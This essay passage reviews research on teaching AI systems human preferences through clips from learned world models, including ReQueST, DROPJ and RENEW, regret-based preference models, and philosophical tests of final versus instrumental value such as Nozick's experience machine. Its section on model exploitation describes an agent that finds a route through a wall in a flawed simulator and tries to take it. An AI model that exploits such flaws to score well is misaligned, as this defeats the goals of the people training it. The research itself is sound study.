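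In Car Racing, the strictest setting did best. When the search could choose states freely, it produced incomprehensible clips even with a heavy weight on realism, so the researchers also made every clip begin from a real recorded frame. They offer two explanations for the strictest setting's success. The first is that Car Racing was the only task in which test episodes started the same way as training episodes, so strange clips taught the system about situations it would not meet in testing. The second is that strange clips are hard for a user to interpret. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because the user was a program.

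With real users, the trade-off looks worse than the formula implies, because even the strictest setting does not prevent the world model's own errors. Rahtz's clips all came from that setting, and the apples in them still shimmered.

### Letting a person drive

If it is hard to produce clips that are both informative and readable by search, a person playing inside the simulator might do better. Kazantzidis and colleagues tested their version of this idea, DROPJ, with real users in Car Racing. They needed real users because the game's scoring rule can't score a drive that exists only in a world model.

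The experimenters first recorded 600 ordinary games, mostly of careful driving with some deliberate mistakes, and trained the world model on them. A person then drove in the simulator for ten episodes of about 30 seconds each, sometimes going onto the grass on purpose. The system cut these drives into short clips and showed them in random pairs. For each pair, the person said whether each clip was safe. If only one was safe, it won automatically. If both were safe, the person chose the one they preferred or called it a tie. They could also skip the pair.

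The safety answers are the *justifications* in the method's full name. They enter the training through a standard formula for comparisons:

P(clip 1 preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the reward model predicts for the two clips. When clip 1 wins because clip 2 is unsafe, training pulls this probability towards 1. When both clips are safe and clip 1 is better, training pulls it towards 0.75. The probability reaches 0.75 when R₁ exceeds R₂ by about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3), and training then stops widening the gap. The probability can never reach 1, so training keeps pushing the predicted rewards of safe and unsafe clips further apart. Kazantzidis and colleagues state as a theorem that this makes the reward model put safety first. Their proof shows only that unsafe clips affect training more strongly while the model's predictions are still uncertain.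 They also chose the figure of 0.75 themselves, and that choice affects how much weight the labeller's safety judgements carry.

DROPJ took much less time than ReQueST. ReQueST needed more than three minutes to synthesize one 50-step clip, and its best model required 75 clips, or about 242 minutes of waiting. Playing to produce the clips for DROPJ took five minutes. Judging the clips then took about 102 minutes with ReQueST and 66 with DROPJ. On one measure of variety, the played clips scored 25.6 and the synthesized ones 14.4.

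To find out which part of the method helped, the researchers also tested versions in which a person played but then gave ReQueST's three labels, or gave plain preferences with or without ties. As an upper bound on performance, they used ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. It earned a mean return of about 2,800 but spent about 50,000 steps on the grass during training. The other methods spent none because they trained entirely in the simulator. The table shows the results of significance tests, with ten test drives for each method.

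| Comparison | Return | Time on grass |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on played clips, against ReQueST | Higher, but only weakly significant (p = 0.06) | No difference |
| DROPJ, against labels on played clips | Higher (p = 0.0002) | Lower (p = 0.015) |
| DROPJ, against preferences without ties | No clear difference (p = 0.16) | Lower (p = 0.004) |
| DROPJ, against preferences with ties | Lower (p = 0.006) | Lower (p = 0.02) |

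Playing saved a lot of time and may have improved driving a little. Preferences improved it more, and the safety question made the car more careful but somewhat slower. The DROPJ car slowed down for bends and stayed on the road, while the others often didn't slow down and clipped the grass or spun out.

These p-values compare test drives. One person's answers trained all the reward models in the table, so the tests show that those particular models lead to different driving, but not that another labeller's answers would produce the same differences. Kazantzidis and colleagues used a second labeller for DROPJ, whose model earned a return of 2,086 and never touched the grass. Its performance was not significantly different from that of the first labeller's model (p = 0.68). This is reassuring, but the experiment still included only two labellers.

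### Where two viewers disagree

The second labeller's answers also show how clearly people can read clips from this kind of simulator. Both labellers skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, some because the world model had drawn things that made no sense and others because the comparison was too ambiguous. Of the remaining pairs, 325 included at least one unsafe clip and 103 had two safe ones. When both people answered, they contradicted each other on about 2% of the pairs with an unsafe clip, where they had to judge whether a car had left the road, and on about 23% of the pairs with two safe clips, where they had to judge which drive was better.

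Skipping a clip is more honest than drawing a zero, because it keeps guesses out of the data, but it also leaves a gap. A world model presumably produces its worst clips in situations where it has the least recorded data, which are the situations where synthesized clips were supposed to help.

When the researchers deliberately changed 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, DROPJ lost only a little performance. Wrong answers about unsafe clips did far more damage. DROPJ showed some resistance to error rates up to 10%, but its performance collapsed beyond 15%. A 2% rate of disagreement between labellers is comfortably below these levels, provided that errors show up as disagreement. If the simulator drew a kerb in a way that misled everyone, two labellers would agree and both be wrong.

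The DROPJ car still drove fairly well when its world model was trained on only 25 games instead of 600, even though the simulator could barely draw a bend. With 10 games, the car could hardly drive at all.

The most revealing failure came when the researchers changed the colours of both the road and the grass. The car drove much worse, although it had coped when they changed either colour alone. They suspect that the reward model had learned to reward grey and penalise green. The labellers presumably cared about roads and grass, not colours, but the road was grey and the grass was green in every clip they saw, so their answers fitted either explanation. This is the same problem as in the key and door example, except that a visual cue takes the place of the means to an end. Clips of a red road beside blue grass would have distinguished the two explanations, but the world model had not been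 trained on such scenes and had no basis for generating them. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest varying the colours in the original recordings, which works if the designer already suspects that colour is the problem.

A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars, and the labeller now named the worst thing that happened in each pair. Changing the weight on each reason could make the car more careful about one hazard and less careful about another. But lowering the weight on hitting other cars also made the car hit more potholes, because collisions knocked it into them. The labeller had also marked down clips in which the car was heading for an obstacle, even if the clip ended before it got there. In both cases an event mattered partly because of what it led to, which separate weights for each hazard could not represent.

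### Through the wall

A clip can also be clear and still show something that could never happen. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates this with two clips of a maze that have the same start and the same goal. In one, the figure goes round the wall and arrives in seven steps, while in the other it passes through the wall and arrives in three. A labeller asked which clip is better at the task may prefer the short one, but may reject it when asked which is more physically realistic.

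People who prefer the short clip may be expressing what they want correctly, since anyone who wants the figure to reach the goal has good reason to like a three-step route. The harm comes when an agent plans with the same world model, finds the route through the wall and tries to take it in the real maze. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call this *model exploitation* and argue that asking people about success can reinforce it.

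The ambiguity is more serious for someone trying to tell ends from means. In the example of the building with the locked door, a faulty clip might show the figure walking straight through the door without a key, while a second clip shows it fetching the key first. Some viewers will treat the first clip as if the door were open and answer as they would if someone had really opened it. Among these viewers, a person for whom the key is only a means will prefer the first clip (6 against 2), and a person who values the key at 5 in itself will prefer the second (7 against 6), so the choice reveals which kind of person is answering. Other viewers will reject the first clip because nobody can walk through a door, and they will choose the second whatever they think of keys. An observer who doesn't know their reason will conclude that they want the key for its own sake, even if they don't.

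RENEW collects judgements only about realism and uses them to repair the world model. It uses the comparison formula above but replaces each clip's reward with the logarithm of the clip's probability. The formula then simplifies to p₁ / (p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the world model gives the two clips. Suppose the world model gives 0.3 to a step through the wall and 0.1 to a step that stops at the wall. The formula then predicts that a labeller will call the first more realistic 75% of the time. When labellers keep choosing the second, training shifts probability towards it.

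A model that learned the rules of a world from scratch this way needed around a million labels to match one trained on 1,000 observed transitions. Repairing a model that is already mostly right takes far fewer, especially if the labels are for transitions on which several copies of the model disagree. With 1,600 labels chosen this way, accuracy in 10-by-10 mazes rose from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the same number of transitions were chosen at random. The gain was smaller in larger mazes, and random choice sometimes did better in two simple tasks with continuous motion. A preference took about seven seconds in Car Racing. At that rate, one person would need about three hours to give 1,600 labels and about 2,000 hours to give a million.

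A synthetic oracle, not a person, gave all of these labels by comparing each imagined step with the true one and picking the closer match. Bhamidipaty and colleagues list this as a limitation. The experiment did not test whether people would notice a figure passing through a wall, or whether changing the question would change their answers. The researchers have good grounds for expecting people to notice, since even infants expect objects to be solid.

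Even a perfectly repaired simulator would show the door locked, as it is in the real building. Showing people an open door requires clips that realistically depict a building that doesn't exist. A labeller could help with that too, but only after being told which rules have changed.

### Mistakes that look right

Since 2025, researchers have been building world models from large video generators, whose pictures are far more detailed than Rahtz's flickering arena. A search of the work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that used people's judgments of such clips to teach a system what they wanted. People have judged many of these clips for other purposes, mostly to test whether a model's videos obey physics or whether a robot's control program is likely to succeed. *WorldModelBench* (2025) alone drew on 67,000 human annotations, by Bhamidipaty and colleagues' count. These studies don't measure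 anyone's final goals, but they do show what people can and can't see in realistic simulated clips.

Some studies are careful about what they ask annotators to judge. In *VideoPhy-2* (2025), twelve annotators judged whether a clip was physically sensible without seeing the instruction that had produced it, because knowing what was supposed to happen might have biased them. Other studies combine several judgments into one preference. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) had fifteen annotators rate clips from 1 to 5 on reasoning, consistency and looks, then weighted the ratings 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to decide which clip was preferred. A clip with a 3 for reasoning and 5s for the rest scores 4.2, which beats a clip with a 5 for reasoning and 3s for the rest, at 3.8. A system that learned from this preference would get no signal that the winner made less sense.

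*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports the most encouraging result. It used Google's Veo video model to look for dangerous behaviour in robots. In one invented scene, a robot told to quickly grab a red block touched a person's hand with its gripper. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with real props and observed the unsafe behaviour that the model had predicted. Most work on invented clips lacks this kind of check against reality, although the check covered robot behaviour rather than human preferences.

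A clip is useful in such a test only if it ends the way the real attempt would have. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robots' behaviour, calls this *outcome preservation*. Clips that lack it tend to show success where the real attempt would have failed. In *DreamTrue* (2026), people watched generated clips of two-armed robots and recorded whether each task succeeded, and the researchers compared these verdicts with the true outcomes from a conventional simulator. Clips from the baseline world model often showed a finished task after a grasp that had actually failed. Success rates estimated from those clips were off by 12.9 percentage points on average, and an improved world model reduced the error to 7.1 points.

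Some faults are easy to spot. According to *RoboWorld* (2026), objects in its generated scenes may fall apart or change shape once the robot touches them. In *PiL-World* (2026), judges watched each clip and marked the frame with the first obvious hallucination. But a clip can wrongly show the robot succeeding without containing any such frame. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), three volunteers watched 15 clips generated from robot actions that had failed in reality. They could answer "successful", "failed" or "unclear". Nobody chose "unclear", and the majority called 8 of the 15 clips successful. After the researchers repaired the world model, the majority called none successful.

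The experiment was small, but it suggests a limit to what careful labellers can do. The volunteers saw only the generated video, not a recording of the real outcome. Rahtz's contractors knew something was wrong when they saw a blur, but these viewers saw no reason to doubt the clip. If someone wanted the task done and labelled one of these clips "good", the label would accurately report what they wanted. But the reward models in ReQueST and DROPJ take both the state and the action as input, so they could learn from that label to reward an action that fails in the real environment.

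## Do labels on a clip record the final goal or progress towards it?

A label can be ambiguous even when the clip is accurate and the viewer is honest. Most clips last a few seconds and end before what the viewer wants has happened. A viewer who calls such a clip "good" may mean that something good happens in it, or that it shows progress towards something good. If viewers mean progress, their labels will reward instrumental steps as well as final goals, and a system that learns from the labels must account for this.

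### Two ways to score a clip

Most systems that learn from comparisons assume that people judge a segment by its *partial return*, the total reward collected within it:

partial return = r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people pay more attention to *regret*, which is how far the behaviour in a segment falls short of the best that was possible from its start. Let V(s) be the most reward an agent can still collect from state s onwards. If every action has only one possible outcome, then

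regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]

The term in brackets is the reward the agent collected in the segment plus the most it can still collect afterwards. A segment without mistakes has a regret of 0, and each mistake raises the regret.

DROPJ's comparison formula can use either score. Regret has a minus sign in the formula, so a clip with less regret is more likely to be preferred.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a speeding car. In the first, the car is heading for a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, the car is about to crash but escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because the scrape lowers the second clip's return and the crash hasn't happened yet. The first clip also has the higher regret, because the car's prospects have become much worse. Most people would presumably prefer the second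 clip.

When luck plays a part, the full regret model scores the decision regardless of how it turned out. A clip of someone winning the lottery has a high partial return, but it has some regret if buying the ticket was a bad bet.

### How people judged a delivery van

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who compared short routes of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned 50 dollars for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Each step cost 1 dollar on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Coins added 1 dollar, and roadblocks subtracted 1. The subjects learned these rules by driving the van, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of routes. The researchers excluded anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

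Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate both scores for every route and see which one predicted the choices better. They measured this with cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the choices people made. The last column of the table converts each loss into a typical probability (a geometric mean).

| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
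|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model did better, but neither model predicted individual choices well. Some of the error was unavoidable, because subjects could call two routes equally good, and no model can get a loss below 0.69 on those answers. A more direct test used only pairs with the same difference in partial return. People still tended to prefer the route that did more to improve the van's prospects, with correlations of at least 0.3.

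The regret model also needed fewer preferences to produce good driving in a simulated van. With about 18 to 90 preferences, it led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model did, and with 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. The researchers had even collected extra preferences to help the partial-return model, which had produced worse-than-random driving without them.

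This is fairly good evidence that people judge progress as well as outcomes. But the researchers told the subjects what to want, so the study shows how people turn known rewards into preferences, not how well they know their own final goals.

Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited preferences based on regret are enough to find a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. Preferences based on partial return do not guarantee this. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes no comparison between clips of equal length, but the agent would then learn to avoid the goal instead of hurrying to it.

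The guarantee for regret, though, covers best behaviour only in the environment where people gave their preferences, which limits its use for telling means from ends. While the door in the key example is locked, every possible clip has the same regret on account A as on account C, where walking in without a key is worth −5.

### Four steps towards the key

Suppose the person judging the clips is type A, the door is locked, and the key lies halfway along the eight-step route to the treasure. At the start, the best possible total is 10 − 8 = 2.

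One clip shows the figure walking four steps to the key. Its partial return is −4. The treasure is now four steps away, so the figure can still collect 10 − 4 = 6, and the regret is 2 − (−4 + 6) = 0. Another clip shows the figure walking four steps in the opposite direction. Its partial return is also −4, but the treasure is now twelve steps away and no longer worth fetching. The best the figure can do is give up and collect 0, so the regret is 2 − (−4 + 0) = 6. (If it had to finish the trip anyway, the regret would be 8.)

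A person who judges by regret will almost certainly prefer the clip of the walk to the key. A learner that assumes partial return has to explain this preference by giving that clip a higher total reward than the other, although the true totals are equal. It therefore puts reward on the key or on the steps towards it, even though the person cares only about the treasure and the effort.

### When is the mistake harmless?

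Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) showed in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that if people judge by regret, the "reward" such a learner assigns to each step is an estimate of the step's *optimal advantage*, which is the negative of its regret. In the locked building, every step along the best route scores 0. Giving up at the start and taking a first step in the wrong direction both score −2.

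An agent that adds up these scores can't do better than 0, and it gets 0 by fetching the key and going on to the treasure, which is what the person wanted. The mistake is therefore harmless as long as the best action in every state scores exactly 0. It can even help, because the agent gets feedback at every step instead of only at the treasure. In the researchers' tests, agents learned faster from the estimated advantages than from the true rewards.

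But a learned estimate won't be exact. If errors let the agent gain a little score by walking in a circle, it can circle forever and never finish. The agent will rush to end the task if every circle loses a little, even where carrying on would be better. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations in small grid worlds, comparing agents that added up the learned scores with agents that simply took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those, whether circling gained or lost score predicted which would do better. Extending the clips with steps after the end of the task, where nothing more happens, brought the best scores closer to 0. A program that followed the regret model generated all the preferences in these tests.

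The researchers use this result to explain why training chatbots on human preferences works. The labeller usually compares single replies, and the training treats each reply as a separate task, so the chatbot learns to give the highest-scoring reply at each turn. This is the correct way to use an advantage, so the chatbot can behave well even if its "reward" only records which replies were good choices.

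The mistake matters once someone opens the door. The old route still has the best scores in the agent's table, because each step of fetching the key scored 0 and leaving that route scored less. The step through the doorway without a key has only an extrapolated score. Unless that score is high, the agent will fetch a key it doesn't need and end up with 2 instead of 6. A learner that had found the true rewards would plan again and walk straight in. Knox and colleagues mention that true reward functions may carry over better when the dynamics change, but they did not test this.

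### Standing beside the apple

Labels do more damage when they score how good a position is instead of whether a step improved it, because an agent can then collect the score repeatedly by staying where it is.

Marklund and colleagues show how much harm this can do in an environment with three states. The agent waits in a common state, passes through an instrumental state with a reward of −1 and reaches a goal with a large reward, then has to wait again. Suppose the goal is worth 20, the wait lasts about 100 steps and the learner gives the instrumental state a reward of 1 instead of −1. On the learned rewards, an agent that keeps returning to the goal collects about 0.2 per step, while one that stays in the instrumental state collects 1. The second agent scores five times as high, but its true reward is −1 at every step, the worst possible result. They prove that in this environment even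 a slight mixture of reward and future prospects is enough to cause this failure, provided that the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough. They expect trouble wherever an agent can reach the most rewarding states only rarely but can stay indefinitely in states that merely lead to them.

In the apple task that Rahtz and colleagues used with ReQueST, the labelling rule caused the problem. They told the contractor to base the reward sketches on the distance to the nearest visible apple. The goal was to eat apples, but an eaten apple disappears, so, as they point out, the best policy under these sketches would be to walk up to an apple and stay there.

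They solved this with a hand-written rule. The sketches ran from −1 to 1, and the agent received a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. This pattern occurs when the agent eats an apple and the apple vanishes. It could presumably also occur when the simulator loses track of an apple, which it often did.

The system learned how to make progress from the human labels, and the researchers supplied the final goal. They divided the work this way because few clips showed eating, whereas almost any clip with a visible apple contained some information about distance. But for this fix, the researchers had to know the final goal already and recognize it from a sudden drop in a number. To write such a rule for Alice, they would first have to find out whether she likes vegetables.

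### Opening the door in the clip

A clip with altered dynamics can do better, because the change can make a useful step useless. With the door open, the best total for a person of type A is 6. After the four-step walk to the key, the figure has a total of −4 and can still collect 6, so the same walk now has a regret of 6 − (−4 + 6) = 4. The table adds account B, under which the key is worth 5 in itself, and assumes the trip ends at the treasure.

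| Four-step clip | Partial return, A | Regret, A | Partial return, B | Regret, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door locked, to the key | −4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Door locked, away from the key | −4 | 6 | −4 | 8 |
| Door open, to the key | −4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Door open, straight to the treasure | 6 | 0 | 6 | 1 |

If people judge by regret, both types prefer the walk to the key while the door is locked. When the door is open, type A prefers the straight walk but type B still prefers the walk to the key, so their answers show which type they are.

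If people judge by partial return, these clips give the opposite result. The locked-door comparison distinguishes the types, because A has no preference between the two walks and B prefers the one that reaches the key. The open-door comparison doesn't, because both types prefer the only clip that contains the treasure. An observer who doesn't know how people judge can't tell which comparison to trust.

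Longer clips remove this problem. Knox and colleagues note that the two models give the same answer when both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, provided chance plays no part. If both clips continue until the figure has the treasure, then with the door open the two types choose different clips under either model, since A compares 6 with 2 and B compares 6 with 7. With the door locked, running the clips to the end would not be enough to distinguish the types, because every route to the treasure then includes the key, which adds the same value to both clips.

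### What if the viewer doesn't know the door is open?

Regret depends on what could have happened, so a viewer has to know the rules to judge it. Suppose a clip shows the figure approaching the open door and ends just before the figure reaches the doorway. A viewer of type A who believes the door is locked will think the figure is wasting its time, and will prefer a clip in which it goes to the key. A learner that assumes the viewer knows the door is open will infer that the viewer values keys for their own sake.

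Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a similar error. A person wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, so they prefer a clip in which it moves left. A learner that uses the real rules and assumes the person chooses clips by regret will infer that something on the left is valuable.

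Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, which is the partial return plus the viewer's own estimate of what will follow. The estimate doesn't have to be correct, because the learner infers the rewards and the estimates separately. In a simulation on a 5-by-5 grid, two artificial viewers had the same reward function but disagreed about whether the robot could pass through the walls and come out on the other side. The learner recovered the reward function from either viewer's choices, but it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons for reasonable accuracy. It learned faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state, because the viewer's estimate then adds the same amount to each and cancels out.

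This would be a good solution if people judged by bootstrapped return, as the artificial viewers did. But Marklund and Van Roy find that none of the three models reliably recovers what people want if they judge by regret and have the rules wrong. It is therefore safer to tell viewers exactly what has changed, and check that they have understood, than to rely on the learner to correct for their mistakes.

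### Predicting what the figure will do next

Regret also demands a lot of a viewer who knows the rules, since they have to judge the clip against the best possible behaviour. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object that people often don't know what that is. Their model assumes that viewers add up the reward in the clip and then estimate how the figure would do if it carried on in the same way:

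score = discounted reward before the last step + βⁿ⁻¹ Q(last step)

Here n is the length of the clip, β is the discount factor and Q is the expected reward from the last step onwards under the behaviour shown. A viewer of type A might like a walk to the key for the locked building if the figure seems to be on its way to the treasure, but dislike the same walk if the figure seems to be collecting keys at random.

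The formula also implies that labels on longer clips depend less on the viewer's guesses about the future. With β at 0.99, the forecast has a weight of 0.96 in a 5-step clip and 0.61 in a 50-step clip. But a viewer can judge fewer long clips in the same time. In tests on a simulated running robot, the best clip length increased as the budget for labels grew.

SP3O uses such preferences to train behaviour directly, without learning a reward function. On three simulated robots, it beat three rival methods at the longest time limits with at least one of the clip lengths tried. When the task was to make a language model's output less toxic, it did better than one rival and about as well as another. No people took part; a program calculated the robot preferences from the true rewards, including those the robot collected after the clip, and a classifier scored the toxicity. The results show that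 an algorithm can learn well from labels that include progress, but they are not evidence that people judge clips this way. Because SP3O doesn't learn a reward function, there is also nothing from which to work out what the person would want if the door were open.

### Changing how people answer

Another response is to change the labels instead of the learner. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to judge by either partial return or regret. They used a delivery game like the earlier one, again told all participants the rewards, and compared each group with a control group.

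| What the researchers did | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the score beside each clip | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught people to calculate the score | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught them in one game and tested them in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

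Displaying the score works, but only as a proof of concept, because anyone who can calculate the score already knows the rewards. Training people is more practical. The researchers suspect that regret training failed to carry over to the new game because calculating regret tired people. There was also less room for improvement, since the untrained control group already followed the regret model more closely than people trained in partial return followed the partial return model. Following a model more closely also did not always help the learner. In the second experiment, people trained to use partial return did use it, but the reward functions learned from their answers were worse than those learned from the control group's.

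The easiest method is to change the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage regret. In a later version of the game, with tunnels that sent the van to random places, they tried "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider how well the van had ended up, including by luck, but the only significant shift was towards regret, which ignores luck.

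The question about immediate outcomes is the most interesting one for separating means from ends. If people took it literally, it would work even with the door locked. A person of type A would have no preference between four steps towards the key and four steps away from it, while a person of type B would choose the walk that ends with the key. However, the shift in the experiment was small, and the subjects could consult a list of what each outcome was worth. Without such a list, people have to decide for themselves whether picking up a key is a good outcome or only makes one more likely.

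## What does "would you still want this if…?" test?

A questioner can use a counterfactual to ask directly whether a person wants something as a means or as an end, which a label on a clip leaves unclear. The questioner supposes that the thing no longer serves a certain purpose, holds everything else fixed, and asks whether the person would still want it. For example, the questioner might ask Alice, "If vegetables did nothing for your health, would you still choose them over ice cream?"

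A questioner can remove a purpose by taking away the end, as in the building with no treasure, so Alice would imagine that nothing she eats affects her health. The questioner can also keep the end but make the means unnecessary, as with the open door, so Alice would imagine a pill that does everything for her that vegetables do. People often, but not always, give the same answer to both versions.

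### What do "yes" and "no" support?

Suppose ice cream is worth 3 to Alice, and she has up to three reasons to eat vegetables: she enjoys them, they are good for her health, and eating them pleases her mother, who grows them. The table shows four possible versions of Alice.

| Alice's reasons | Enjoyment | Health | Her mother | Total | Total without health | Still chooses vegetables? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
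| Health and enjoyment | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 | Yes |
| Health and her mother | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | Yes |
| Health and a little enjoyment | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 2 | No |
| Health alone | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | No |

All four Alices choose vegetables today. If Alice answers "yes", health is not her only reason, which rules out the last row. But she may still not enjoy vegetables and eat them to please her mother. If she answers "no", her other reasons are worth less to her than the ice cream. They may still be worth something, since the Alice who enjoys vegetables a little would choose vegetables over a dry biscuit.

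A "yes" is therefore evidence of a final goal only if the questioner has also ruled out the other purposes, for example by asking, "And if your mother didn't mind either?" The questioner can keep asking such questions but can't be sure of having covered every purpose, because people don't always know their own reasons.

Habit is harder to deal with, because it isn't a purpose that anyone can imagine away. After twenty years of eating vegetables every evening, Alice may say "yes" because she can't picture dinner without them. Or she may have come to like them, in which case "yes" is the right answer, even though she started for her health. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, gives the example of a miser, who values money for its own sake although it is only good for what it buys. We might tell a habit from an acquired taste by asking how much trouble Alice would go to if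 the local shop stopped selling vegetables. She probably wouldn't travel across town for them out of habit alone.

### Moore's isolated worlds

G. E. Moore's method of imagining a thing in isolation removes all of its purposes at once. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he recommends this to guard against the common mistake of supposing that whatever we cannot do without must be good in itself. He argues that if we imagine a world containing nothing but a mere means, we immediately see that it is worthless. He thinks freedom, for example, has no value of its own, though perhaps nothing very good can exist without it. Many people would disagree, and the method gives them and Moore no way to settle the matter except to imagine the case again.

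Moore's method for judging what is good can also be applied to what a person wants, but a problem he noticed carries over too. A whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts, a principle he called "organic unities". He considers the emotion that someone feels on hearing Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. He says the emotion would have little or no value without awareness of the notes, as would hearing the notes without the emotion, but the two together are very valuable. If a questioner removed each part in turn, the listener would answer "no" both times, and the questioner might conclude that each part was only a means to something else. But the listener wants the two together and nothing further. The table of Alice's reasons cannot represent this case because its values simply add up.

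Isolation is also hard to carry out. Moore himself says that we can't compare the values of things unless we have them before our minds, and it is hard to imagine a world that contains one feeling and nothing else. People can picture a situation with a single purpose removed, but all the other purposes remain. Removing more of them makes the situation harder to picture, which gives us less reason to trust the answer.

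### Things valued for their connections

In *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983), Christine Korsgaard objected that Moore had conflated two distinctions. One is between ends and means, and the other is between things that are good in themselves and things that get their goodness from some other source. A person can want something as an end even though its value depends on its surroundings. Moore's method considers the thing in isolation from those surroundings, where it has no value, and so classifies it as a mere means.

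Korsgaard's best-known example is a mink coat, which Tucker discusses in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*. People who want a mink coat would not exchange it for a plastic parka, even a warmer one. But Korsgaard adds that nobody would care about coats at all if human beings did not feel the cold. So people would still want the coat if they could get warmth some other way, but not if they no longer needed warmth.

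Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, goes further and argues that a thing's value as an end may even depend on its usefulness. He considers the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. That use is long past, so a questioner has no future use to imagine away. Yet people might reasonably value the pen for its own sake because of what Lincoln did with it. In an otherwise empty world, it would be an ordinary pen. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, also hold that some things are valuable as ends because of their relations to other things. Their example is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. They argue that people who idolize Diana do not value the dress merely as a means of connection to her.

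Tucker thinks all these examples fail. He argues that the pen is valuable because it was useful, and that it was useful because of the good it helped bring about. The pen's value therefore comes from the value of something else, so it can't be final. A defender could answer that a thing has final value as long as its value does not come *only* from something else. Tucker replies that this would give ordinary tools final value too, since a knife's usefulness depends partly on its own shape. He suggests that the pen, the dress and the coat have *sentimental value* instead.

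If final value has to be underived, Tucker's argument is hard to reject. But whether a value is called "final" matters less to someone trying to find out what a person wants. Langton describes a man called Rudolph who values his wedding ring because of its link to his marriage. He values it neither as an end nor for its effects, so Langton argues that there are more ways of valuing things than the two Korsgaard lists. An observer who took the ring for a means might offer Rudolph a better means, while one who took it for an unconditional end would expect him to treasure it just as much if the marriage had never happened.

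To test whether Rudolph wants the ring only for its effects, we can ask, "Would you still want the ring if it were no use to you?" We can then test whether its history matters to him by asking, "Would you want an exact copy just as much?" He would presumably say "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, and a questioner who asked only one of them would misunderstand why he wants the ring.

### The experience machine

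The most famous question of this kind comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In 1974 he imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, and asked whether they should plug in for life. Users would float in a tank with electrodes on their brains, and would think and feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend.

Nozick was arguing against *hedonism*, the view that only pleasure is good for us in itself. His question works like the open door because the imagined machine supplies good experiences without the friendships and achievements that usually produce them. Anyone who wants friendships and achievements only for the experience should plug in. If people refuse, the natural explanation is that they also want contact with reality for its own sake. Philosophers found this so convincing that textbooks routinely presented hedonism as false because of it,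 according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*.

The argument depends on the refusals having no better explanation. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, De Brigard (2010) proposed that people don't want to abandon the life they know. He tested this by telling undergraduates that they were already in the machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, the students had not studied philosophy before. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave first-year students one of seven versions, including Nozick's. In another, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine, where he had nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences, and must choose permanently between that life and his real one. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience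 Machine*, Rowland (2017) recruited people online and made Boris's two possible lives equally happy.

| Situation | Study | People | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are in reality, as in Nozick's version | Weijers | 79 | 16% |
| You are in the machine; in reality you are in a maximum-security prison | De Brigard | 24 | 87% |
| You are in the machine; in reality you are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | De Brigard | 24 | 50% |
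| Boris has lived in both and is happier in the machine | Weijers | 77 | 55% |
| Boris has lived in both and would be equally happy in either | Rowland | 81 | 10% |

(Rowland gives the number of people who judged Weijers's version of Boris as 82, but Weijers's own notes give 77, which fits the percentage better.)

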